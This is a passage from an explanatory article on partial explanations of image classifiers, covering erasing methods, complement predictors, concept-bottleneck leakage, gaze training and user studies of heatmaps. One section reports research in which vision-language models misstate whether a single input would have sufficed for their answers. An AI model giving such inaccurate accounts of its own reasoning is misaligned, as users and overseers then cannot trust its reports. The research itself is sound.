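2. Compute the class map of each training image for its correct label, and select the brightest area.
3. Fill that area with the average colour of the training images.
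4. Train the network again on the altered images, and repeat until it can no longer learn to classify them well.
5. Merge the erased areas of each image.

The researchers used the merged areas to train another network, which assigns a label to every pixel. They tested it on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection with 20 kinds of object. These are some of its IoU scores, in percent:

| Rounds merged | All classes | Birds | Cars | Chairs |
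|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 29.2 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 49.5 | 60.9 | 44.2 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 50.9 | 64.1 | 54.5 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 59.7 | 59.0 | 9.6 |

By the fourth round, some images had lost most of the object, and the network had to rely on the surroundings. Wei and colleagues therefore kept only the first three rounds. But scores for cars were still rising in the fourth round, while scores for chairs fell from the start, so no single stopping point suits every class.

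For a birder, the main problem is that each round produces a new network. If erasing the cheek makes a retrained version of network C learn to use the wing, the merged map shows both field marks, but the original network C still ignores the wing. A heatmap averaged over an ensemble has the same weakness. The shape of the erased regions may also reveal the correct label, because the program used that label to compute the map. A retrained network could therefore learn to recognise some classes by the outline of what is missing.

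Later methods do the erasing while training a single system. *Find it if You Can* (2020) describes a version that erases parts of the network's internal feature maps instead of the image, and proposes its own version, which uses two models with opposing objectives. Another method, adversarial complementary learning (ACoL), gives the network two heads. It finds the areas that score highest in one head and erases them from an internal feature map, so the other head must learn from the rest.

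### Hiding patches at random

A simpler method needs only one round of training and no maps to decide what to hide. Singh and Lee (2017), in *Hide-and-Seek*, divide each training image into square patches, for example 16 patches of 56 by 56 pixels, and hide each patch with a probability of one half. Each time the image is used, they draw a new pattern. They again fill the hidden patches with the average colour of the training set, which keeps the average response of the network's first filters about the same as on a complete image. After training, the network receives whole images.

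Suppose the duck's cheek and wing lie in different patches. Each time the photograph appears in training, it is then equally likely to show both, only the cheek, only the wing, or neither. When only the wing is visible, the network can't use the cheek to reduce its error, so training still pushes it to learn the wing. A drawback is that when neither is visible, the network can only use the water and the rest of the bird to predict the label.

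Singh and Lee tested the method on ImageNet. Localisation in this table is the share of images in which a box around the bright area of the correct label's map had an IoU above 0.5 with the true box:

| Training | Localisation | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, whole images | 54.9% | 60.2% |
| AlexNet, Hide-and-Seek with mixed patch sizes | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| GoogLeNet, whole images | 58.4% | 72.0% |
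| GoogLeNet, Hide-and-Seek with 32-pixel patches | 60.3% | 70.7% |

Averaging five AlexNets trained on whole images gave a localisation score of 56.9%, lower than that of one network trained with hidden patches. However, hiding patches reduced classification accuracy by 1.3 to 1.5 points. Singh and Lee suggest that a network that has never seen a complete image may not learn how some parts relate to one another. Hiding more patches made the problem worse, and the share of images with both the right label and a good box fell from 37.8% to 34.2% when they raised the probability of hiding a patch from 25% to 75%.

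Unlike adversarial erasing, Hide-and-Seek changes the network that gives the answer. Its training also rewards recognising the object from whichever parts are visible, so it should push networks B and C towards network A, which can use either field mark. But Singh and Lee tested on whole images, so their scores don't show whether the network can recognise a dog from its body when the face is hidden. If the training succeeds, a heatmap made by removing one region at a time could become darker as the network learns to use more of the bird, because this method misses redundant regions.

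### What better coverage is worth

Later tests under equal conditions did not reliably reproduce the gains in localisation. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) point out that researchers had been using true outlines, sometimes those of the test images, to choose thresholds and other settings, and that this had helped some methods more than others. They tried 30 random settings for each method and chose among them using the same small set of outlined images. Averaged over three collections and three network designs, Hide-and-Seek scored 1.4 points below plain class maps, and ACoL 3.7 points below. The results varied widely. On bird photographs, Hide-and-Seek gained 3.5 points with a ResNet50 and lost 4.9 with an Inception network.

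In the same comparison, the networks trained with Hide-and-Seek had higher average accuracy than the plain ones, rather than lower (70.1% against 67.3%), but nearly all of this difference comes from one plain VGG network. It classified only 50.1% of the bird images correctly, while its Hide-and-Seek counterpart reached 75.9%. Without that pair, the averages are 69.4% with Hide-and-Seek and 69.5% without it. Choe and colleagues had chosen the settings for localisation, which may be why the plain network classified so poorly.

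They also trained a simple localiser directly on the outlined images, between about 5 and 25 per class, that the other methods had used only for tuning. It averaged 72.3, compared with 64.5 for plain class maps. A few outlines therefore seem to help more with finding the whole object than a cleverer way of hiding patches does.

The paper's explanation of why labels alone can't settle the matter happens to use a duck. Photographs of ducks show far more water than feet, so a patch of water can be a better sign of a duck than a patch of feet:

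p(duck | feet) / p(duck | water) < 1

When water indicates a duck more strongly than feet do, a map that scores each patch by how strongly it indicates a duck ranks the water above the feet. No threshold can then include the feet and leave out the water, even if the map's probabilities are exactly right. Over-erasing leads to the same problem, because the water remains after the duck has been erased. Choe and colleagues suggest adding photographs of lakes without ducks, which lowers p(duck | water). A classifier that only has to separate two species of goldeneye already has some of this protection, as long as both species appear on the same kinds of water.

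Covering the whole object was still a research goal in 2025. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports better localisation than Grad-CAM and two related methods at every threshold, using a VGG16 network already trained on ImageNet. The method doesn't change the network, so the better coverage must come from how the map is computed. If the wing lights up in such a map, a birder can't conclude that the classifier has started to use it.

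### Penalising evidence left outside the selection

Work on text classifiers attacks the omission more directly. In selective rationalisation, one network, the generator, selects a few words of a text, and another, the predictor, has to give the label from those words alone. Nothing in this arrangement discourages the generator from leaving equally good evidence behind. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, add a complement predictor, which tries to give the label from the words that the generator did not select. Training then repeats three steps:

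1. The generator divides the text into selected and remaining words.
2. The predictor learns to give the label from the selected words, and the complement predictor learns to give it from the remaining ones.
3. The generator changes its selection to help the predictor and hinder the complement predictor, while keeping the selection short and in few pieces.

If L_sel is the predictor's error and L_rest the complement predictor's, the generator pays a penalty of

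max(0, L_sel − L_rest + h)

The penalty is 0 once the error from the remaining words exceeds the error from the selected words by at least h. In the duck example with h = 0.5, selecting only the cheek leaves the wing, which is enough for the complement predictor to identify the species. Both errors are then close to 0, so the penalty is about 0.5. If the generator selects both field marks, the complement predictor can do no better than chance, so its error rises to log 2 (about 0.69) and the penalty is 0.

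This resembles finding a complete explanation, a set of features whose removal must stop the network from predicting the label. But a complete explanation is based on how an existing network responds. The complement predictor is a separate model trained on the features that remain, so it can detect evidence that the main predictor has never used.

Complement control also prevents the generator from passing the label to the predictor in a code. A generator that can work out the label by itself could select the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor would soon learn this code and be right every time, although the selected words explain nothing. Complement control prevents this because the real evidence is still in the remaining text, where the complement predictor can use it.

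Yu and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews, where the task was to tell whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. People had marked the relevant sentences in about 1,000 reviews. One version of the generator first sees the label that an ordinary classifier would give the full text, which makes the code above easier to set up. With about 20% of the words selected, the results were as follows:

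| Generator | Share of marked words found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 83.9% |
| Original, with complement control | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Sees the predicted label | 59.6% | 87.5% |
| Sees the predicted label, with complement control | 79.4% | 86.9% |

A classifier that reads the full text reached 87.6%. Complement control therefore recovered a lot of missing evidence. It lowered the score by 0.6 points for one generator and not at all for the other, and training needed no marked words.

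Complement control still left some informative words unselected. In a harder test that used only the sentences about appearance, the generator that sees the label could select about eight words. With complement control, the sentiment could be predicted from the remaining words with 73.6% accuracy, down from 85.8% without it, while guessing gives about 50%. People who saw only the words left unselected by the full method guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for those left by the original generator.

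The penalty also leads the method to select words that only happen to occur with a label. One task was to name the relation between two marked words. In a sentence about someone working for a software company to pay off college loans, the full method selected "loans" along with the company, and the researchers suspect a bias in the dataset. The method could select water in a photograph in the same way.

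Even when the generator selects every relevant feature, the predictor, which sees only the selection, can ignore some of them. In the duck example, the generator may select the wing only because leaving it out would let the complement predictor use it, while the main predictor still relies on the cheek. Masking the cheek would reveal this, because a predictor that had learned to use the wing would still identify the species correctly.

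### Teaching the names of field marks

Unlike these methods, the multitask learning used by Pazzani and colleagues trains the network to recognize features such as striped wings. One network learns several tasks at once, sharing most of its layers between them but with separate outputs for the species and for attributes such as "short bill" or "wingbars". It can also have outputs for broader groups, such as a bird's family as well as its species, or whether a mole is cancerous as well as the type of cancer.

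To explain an image, the program computes a heatmap for each attribute the network predicts. It then places the tip of an arrow at the heatmap's centre of mass and labels the arrow with the attribute's name. The result looks like the labelled arrows that experienced birders preferred to heatmaps. This method requires someone to record the attributes of the training birds, but not to draw outlines.

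The paper shows an example made with VGG16 and Grad-CAM, and reports similar results with other networks and heatmap methods. It does not report how accurate the jointly trained network is, so we don't know whether joint training makes the species label more or less accurate. It also does not test whether the species label depends on the attributes.

Training a network to recognize an attribute makes that feature available to the species output but doesn't ensure that the output uses it. Imagine a network whose shared layers detect both the cheek and the wing. The wing output uses the wing, but the species output uses only the cheek. An arrow labelled "striped wing" would correctly describe the bird and what the wing output uses, but it would be misleading as an explanation of the species classification.

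Attribute labels can also teach the network to predict one feature from another. The easiest way to obtain the labels is to copy them from a field guide, so that every male common goldeneye gets "round cheek" and "striped wing". The two labels then always occur together, and the network can predict the striped wing by looking at the cheek. An arrow pointing to the head instead of the wing would reveal this, but only to someone who checked it.

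### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

A concept bottleneck model makes the connection between features and label part of the design. It first predicts a list of named features, called concepts, and then computes the label from those predictions alone:

image → concepts → label

Any influence of the image on the label has to pass through the concepts. This also allows a direct test, which is to change a concept by hand and see whether the label follows. Suppose c and w stand for the cheek and the wing, with the value 1 for the common goldeneye's version and −1 for the Barrow's. The last step computes the margin in favour of "common":

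m = 4c + 2w

With both values at 1, the margin is 6 and the confidence is 0.998. Changing the wing to −1 lowers the margin to 2 and the confidence to 0.88, but can't change the label by itself. Changing the cheek instead gives a margin of −2, and the label switches to "Barrow's". If training had given the wing a weight of 0, changing it would have no effect, and the model would predict the wing's pattern without using it to choose the label, just as a multitask network can. So although a bottleneck restricts the label to the listed features, training may leave some of them unused.

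In practice, unlisted features can also affect the classification. The model usually passes on a number for each concept, such as 0.93 for "yellow eye", and that number can carry information about other features, which is called information leakage. Take a bottleneck with "yellow eye" as its only concept. Common and Barrow's goldeneyes both have yellow eyes, so a yes or no answer can't separate them. But if the two steps train together, the model can learn to use the cheek to output 0.99 for a common goldeneye and 0.90 for a Barrow's. Both values mean "yes", so the concept is correct for every photograph, and the last step can still separate the species perfectly with a cut-off at 0.95.

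Training favors this leak because it lowers the total error. With the usual logarithmic error, reporting 0.90 instead of 0.99 raises the error on the eye from 0.01 to 0.11, whereas guessing the species gives an error of 0.69. Accuracy alone would also be misleading, since the leaky model gets every duck right and the model without the leak gets half of them right.

Correcting a concept exposes the leak. If a birder looked at a Barrow's goldeneye and changed the eye concept from 0.90 to 1, the correction would be right, but the value would now be above the cut-off and the label would switch to "common". Rounding each concept to yes or no before the last step prevents this particular leak. Training the last step separately on people's yes-or-no annotations also prevents it, because that step never learns to treat 0.99 and 0.90 differently. Both remedies lose the accuracy that came from leakage.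 A longer list of concepts can recover some of it, but people then have to annotate more features. With a long list, rounding also doesn't fully prevent leakage, because a pattern of small mistakes across many concepts can still encode the species.

Changing a concept's value tests only the second arrow in the diagram, from concept to label. The label may follow the value of "striped wing" exactly, even if the model computes that value from the cheek. Testing the first arrow requires changing the wing in the photograph and checking whether the concept's value changes. If the last step accepts either field mark, changing one concept at a time won't change the label, so the test must also change the cheek and wing together.

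### Gaze, and explanations from other networks

Experts can also guide training by showing where they look. In *Learning How to MIMIC* (2023), Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed used 1,083 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia, congestive heart failure or normal, and recordings of a radiologist's gaze. They tested several networks, including an existing design that learns to classify the X-ray and reproduce the gaze map at the same time.

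Their own method uses no gaze in training. It trains ten networks with different random seeds or orders of examples, along with a discriminator, a further network that tries to tell from a heatmap which of the ten produced it. Each network i tries to classify correctly and to fool the discriminator:

loss = error on the label − β × (discriminator's error in identifying network i)

With β = 0.2, training rewards a network whose heatmap resembles the others'. The discriminator trains only on every second pass through the data because its task is easy. The final answer is the average of the ten networks' outputs. Watson and colleagues reason that features on which all the networks agree are less likely to be chance patterns in the data.

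They then compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with the radiologist's gaze. NSS, the normalised scanpath saliency, is the average standardised brightness of a heatmap at the points where the radiologist looked, so 0 is chance and higher is better. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, lower is better:

| Model | Accuracy | NSS | Divergence | Consistency between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 75.6% | −0.86 | 14.4 | 0.18 |
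| Network trained to reproduce gaze | 76.5% | −0.32 | 9.9 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary ensemble of ten | 79.9% | −0.16 | 3.9 | 0.30 |
| Ensemble trained to agree | 78.9% | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.53 |

The network trained on gaze comes closest here to testing whether added knowledge is used to predict the label. It learned to predict where the radiologist looked, but the heatmap of its diagnosis was still dimmer than average at those points. This suggests that it largely predicted the gaze alongside the diagnosis rather than using it to make the diagnosis. Recording a radiologist's eye movements is expensive, and the gaze-trained network classified about two more X-rays correctly than the plain network, in a test set of roughly 217. The ensemble trained to agree was less accurate than the ordinary ensemble by about the same amount.

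NSS improved substantially, and SHAP heatmaps showed a similar improvement. The fall in divergence is harder to interpret, because this measure heavily penalises a map that is dark where the radiologist looked, and a map can avoid the penalty by spreading out. Spreading out also helps to fool the discriminator. Watson and colleagues note that networks which gave every part of the image equal weight would fool the discriminator completely but give every image the same diagnosis, and that training can be unstable for this reason.

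Agreement with gaze also doesn't show that a network uses more features. A radiologist looks at many places to rule things out, and the comparison did not test whether masking the newly highlighted areas changed the diagnosis. The method could even lead networks to stop using the wing. If nine of eleven duck networks use the cheek and two use the wing, they can satisfy the discriminator by all learning both field marks or, equally well, by the two wing networks switching to the cheek.

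## What a partial explanation says about whether to trust a classifier

Most people who look at a heatmap want to know whether to believe the label. They tend to reason like this:

1. The heatmap shows what the network used.
2. Experts use the same thing.
3. So the network will be right where experts are right.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, studied 30 neurosurgeons who tried a prototype for grading brain tumours. The paper reports that physicians accept or reject a suggested diagnosis based on how reasonable its heatmap looks. Some developers recommend judging predictions this way. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap extended beyond the tumour's edges or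 was mostly blue, the colour for low importance.

### Too much trust and too little

Network C, which uses the goldeneye's cheek and ignores the wing, would pass this test because its heatmap shows that it used the cheek, and birders use the cheek too. But when the cheek is hidden, birders can use the wing instead, and network C can't. Suppose the cheek is hidden in 20 of 100 photographs and the wing is visible in all of them. Network C would identify the bird correctly in the other 80 and guess on the 20, getting about 90 right, while a good birder would get nearly all of them right. The heatmaps for the 80 clear photographs wouldn't show that network C fails when the cheek is hidden.

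The second step is also weaker than it sounds, because the heatmap shows that the network and the expert use the same part of the image, but not whether they use the same feature. Birders look at the shape of the cheek patch, but a network that responded to its size would produce the same bright spot.

The first step fails with network A, which can use either region. If the heatmap shows only the cheek, a birder may conclude that the network doesn't use the wing and dismiss its answer when the duck turns its head, even though the network's confidence is still 0.93. Jin and colleagues warn that a doctor may reject a correct suggestion because the heatmap method worked poorly. They also warn that if developers choose a method because its heatmaps look plausible, those heatmaps can make a wrong suggestion convincing.

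The advice about blue heatmaps could also mislead. Yan and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which relies on gradients, and the OR duck network showed that a gradient-based heatmap can be dark when a network has more evidence than it needs. The advice has some basis, because Yan and colleagues did see heatmaps miss key features in misclassified cases. But its value depends on how often heatmaps also miss key features in correctly classified cases.

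Take an invented app that names 90 of 100 ducks correctly:

| | Plausible heatmap | Implausible heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 72 | 18 |
| Wrong label | 6 | 4 |

A plausible heatmap raises the chance that the label is right from 90% to 92%, and an implausible one lowers it to 82%. A birder who rejected every answer with an implausible heatmap would avoid 4 mistakes and lose 18 correct answers. Jin and colleagues call the relevant property "informative plausibility", meaning that heatmaps look reasonable when the label is right and unreasonable when it is wrong. They recommend first checking that the heatmaps reflect the network truthfully, then testing statistically for informative plausibility. They tested 16 common heatmap methods on two tasks that combine several kinds of medical image, and judged them inadequate on both criteria.

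### A goldeneye behind a reed

Suppose an app identifies a common goldeneye in a clear photograph, and its heatmap highlights only the cheek. In the next photograph, a reed hides the cheek. To decide whether to trust the app there, a birder needs to know why the wing was dark in the first heatmap. The network may not use it, the heatmap may have left it out, or it may not be informative in that photograph. Four tests on the clear photograph help to tell these apart:

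1. Mask the highlighted cheek and see whether the label and the confidence survive.
2. Show the network only the wing, the region the birder would point to.
3. Repeat both tests on networks retrained with other random seeds.
4. Ask several birders to name the species from the wing alone.

The first two tests can give different results because masking the cheek leaves the rest of the photograph in view. It also helps to mask the wing with the cheek visible. These are some possible confidences in "common goldeneye":

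| Cheek masked | Wing alone | Wing masked | What follows about the wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | It can replace the cheek, and the heatmap left it out |
| 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.98 | Something other than the wing alone replaces the cheek |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | It adds evidence, but a confident answer needs both regions |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The network uses it only together with the cheek |
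| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 | There is no sign that the network uses it |

The first row is network A, the third is B and the last is C. Without the extra test, network C would look just like a network that needs both marks. When a reed partly hides the bird, the wing gives the birder a reason to trust the app only in the first row. In the second row, the app may well be right, but its answer could depend on the shape of the head or on the water, and the birder should find out which. In the last two rows, the app's label for a partly hidden bird is no better than a guess, however accurate the app is on clear photographs.

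Masking the cheek patch can give misleading results. A mask that follows the patch's outline leaves a round hole for a common goldeneye and a kidney-shaped one for a Barrow's, so the network can still use the shape. A rectangle of fixed size avoids this. The filler may also push the network towards one species. Covering an equal area of water with the same filler is a simple control, because a similar drop in confidence would suggest that the filler was responsible.

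The absence of a feature can also be informative. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3, which differs from an 8 partly because it lacks a stroke on the left. The common goldeneye lacks the black spur on the side of a Barrow's goldeneye, so a black mask over its flank could look like a spur and change the label without hiding any field mark. Photographs of both species behind real reeds would avoid artificial filler, provided that reeds aren't more common in the pictures of one species.

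The third test concerns how the network was trained. If the app's network is the only one that doesn't use the wing, the developers can use a network from another training run. If most runs don't use it, they should change the training, for instance by adding photographs with hidden cheeks. Even if 26% of runs learn a feature, there is about a 5% chance that none of the ten runs tested will learn it. If no run uses the wing, the developers can train a network with every cheek masked. If that succeeds, it would show that the wing is informative and that the cheek had probably kept the other networks from learning to use it. None of this changes how the app's own network handles the reed.

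For the fourth test, the birders should work separately and name the species instead of outlining the mark, so that they do the same task as the network. If they can't name the species because the wing is in shadow, then the heatmap is correct in not highlighting the wing. The test needs several photographs because a birder guessing between two species will be right about half the time.

### Asking the model whether one input was enough

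As an apparent shortcut, a user can ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words, whether the wing alone would have been enough for its classification. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested such answers in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* by withholding whole inputs, such as the text or the image, rather than regions of one image.

The researchers used ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four tasks. In the first task, the models named a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. In two others, they received the same mathematical problem as text and as a picture, either of which should have been enough to solve it. In the last, they answered questions about driving scenes from six camera views. The researchers split these views into two groups of three so that only one group contained the evidence annotated for each answer.

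Each model first received both inputs and stated what it would have answered from each one alone. The researchers then gave it each input separately and compared its answers with the one it gave with both:

| Task | Either input enough: stated | Either input enough: observed | Both needed: stated | Both needed: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 28.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 38.0% |
| Even or odd functions | 92.6% | 80.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
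| Maximum flow in a graph | 88.3% | 54.6% | 2.1% | 10.9% |
| Driving scenes | 41.3% | 59.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% |

On the first three tasks, the models described their inputs as interchangeable too often. On driving scenes they did so too rarely, and often named one group of cameras when either would have led to the same answer. This resembles a heatmap that shows only one of two redundant regions, but it may not be a mistake. The group that the models' statements singled out had the annotated evidence 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the group that their behaviour singled out. A model can give the same answer without the evidence, perhaps by guessing, so the masking tests on the duck should record confidence as well as the label.

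The models did worse at predicting the effect of an input they hadn't seen. Given only a film's plot summary or only its poster, a typical model predicted that seeing the other would change its answer for 9.6% of films, but its answer changed for 70.1%. For driving scenes, the figures were 1.8% and 28.7%. Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and withheld input, and in the other two no answers changed.

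When a model flagged its input as insufficient, the flag was usually correct. Restoring the missing input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of such cases for films and 100% for driving scenes. But the models had flagged only 13.9% of the film answers that changed and 58.6% of the driving answers that changed. Javadov and colleagues call the unflagged changes "silent sufficiency failures".

Some of the gap depends on the method. A film answer counted as changed if the set of genres differed at all, although a looser comparison lowered the observed rate only to 62.9%. The researchers also told the models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When they removed this hint for two models, the predicted rate for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still far too low. There were only 55 driving questions, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning.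 A model might be more accurate about parts of a photograph than about missing inputs. Until someone tests that, its statement that the wing would have been enough is a useful hypothesis to check with a mask.

### Do heatmaps help people notice a flawed model?

The most direct evidence comes from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In this randomised study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged written cases with chest X-rays. They had to estimate how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. They first judged two cases without AI, with an accuracy of 73.0%. They then judged three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one.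 About half of them also saw heatmaps. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by a statistically insignificant 2.3 points. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have slightly reduced accuracy or recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model. The study is therefore stronger evidence that heatmaps are not a dependable safeguard than that they have no effect.

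The biased predictions had obvious flaws. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. If clinicians often fail to act when a heatmap highlights a plainly irrelevant area, they will probably find it harder to notice when it leaves out a relevant one, although the study didn't test this.

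An uninformative heatmap can make people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a user study in which people tried to learn how a classifier behaves. One group received explanations, another received none, and a control group saw maps of the most visually striking parts of the image, computed without using the classifier. The control group became worse at predicting the classifier's decisions. Li's group reports in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* that in many of its user studies, simple heatmaps increased people's trust in a network without improving their predictions of its output, and sometimes made those predictions worse.

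Ratings of trust are therefore poor evidence that an explanation works, but researchers still collect them. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated from 1 to 5 whether a heatmap gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. A heatmap of network C that highlighted the cheek could get top marks on both. Li's group suggests showing people networks of varying quality and asking them to predict what each will do. People and networks often agree because both are right, and this method separates understanding a network from being good at the task.

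Some studies report large benefits when radiologists see a classifier's heatmaps. In Yan and colleagues' study, six radiologists distinguished two kinds of breast tumour on ultrasound images, first unaided and then, four weeks later, with the network's predictions and heatmaps. Average accuracy rose from 82.7% to 87.6% for senior radiologists and from 64.2% to 82.1% for residents. No group saw the predictions without heatmaps, so the predictions alone may account for the gain. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they could see Grad-CAM heatmaps, and they read about 25% faster. But they always read the same scans without heatmaps first, so familiarity with the scans could explain some of both improvements.

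The wider literature is inconclusive. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and similar methods were more often linked to better opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or named concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. Most of the 24 studies reviewed in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) used heatmaps or other explanations, but only one examined clinicians' trust.

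### Developers, clinicians and scientists

A partial explanation is useful to a developer looking for faults, because one suspicious region, such as the printed characters that indicated COVID-19 on some X-rays, is reason enough to investigate. A heatmap that shows nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that a classifier can be trusted, and some faults can't appear on the image at all. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers trained a network on images in which a red patch served as a shortcut. The network then labelled a sheep "cow" in an image without the patch, so Grad-CAM could not highlight the patch there. The researchers found it by tracing the mistake to the training images that had influenced it most and marking the pixels responsible.

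Developers can also look for patterns across many images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) proposes a table that records how much influence named parts, such as a chihuahua's eyes, have across a set of heatmaps. Such a table could reveal that network A uses the wing if the set included ducks whose cheeks were hidden, since the wing would then be the only useful region. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that automates more of this work by writing hypotheses about a classifier's biases, such as a preference for white dogs, running experiments and revising the hypotheses based on the results.

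A clinician deciding on one patient can't retrain networks and has little time for masking. A wrong suggestion can also strongly influence the decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

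The software could run the masking test in advance and report whether the diagnosis survives without the highlighted region. This would show whether the diagnosis depends on one sign, but not whether it is right. A wrong diagnosis can be just as stable as a right one when the evidence for it is redundant. For example, signs of age are visible in many bones, so the age-based model might well still diagnose pneumonia with several of them masked. The clinician also needs to know how accurate the network has been on similar patients, including those without the usual sign.

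A scientist who wants to find all the signs of a disease misses information whenever a heatmap leaves an informative region unmarked, even if the network never makes a mistake. A union map of several networks suits this purpose better than a heatmap of one. Experts' outlines can't be the final standard for judging these maps. Jin and colleagues argue that a truthful explanation is acceptable even if it contradicts prior knowledge, because it may reveal a new pattern.

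People still have to be able to learn the pattern. Li's group showed non-experts visualisations of concepts extracted from a network that distinguished five similar types of gull, and their accuracy rose from 56% to 72%. On images of four categories of breast cancer cells, people did almost as well as the network after brief practice, so the explanations did not improve their performance.

### Objections to asking for more

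One objection is that an explanation only has to be faithful to the network, whether or not it covers what matters to experts. This is correct for network C, where the dark wing is an accurate explanation. But a full account of network A would include the wing, even if no birder has ever looked at it.

Another objection is that people want short, selective explanations, and students did take longer with structured attention graphs than with heatmaps. But even a photo caption has room to mention redundancy, as in "The cheek, though the wing alone would be enough." Added details need to be chosen carefully, because extra material can also mislead. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an online experiment in which people judged whether eight candidates would pass the bar exam, with help from a biased model. The researchers varied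 the amount of persuasive padding in the explanations and, as the title indicates, found that it led to unjustified support for the model.

For high-stakes uses, some critics would employ only models that are interpretable by design rather than try to explain opaque networks. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, reply that such models, which include linear models and decision trees, often lack the capacity that medical images require. But MedicalPatchNet, the interpretable chest X-ray classifier that scores each patch separately, was as accurate as an ordinary network.

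Still, a transparent model can give a partial explanation. A decision tree might check the shape of the cheek first, and check the wing only if the cheek is hidden. Its explanation for a clear photograph would mention only the cheek, but a birder could read the other branch to see how the tree would classify a bird whose cheek is hidden by a reed. A tree without that branch would be just as easy to read, but it would fail when a reed hides the cheek, as network C does.
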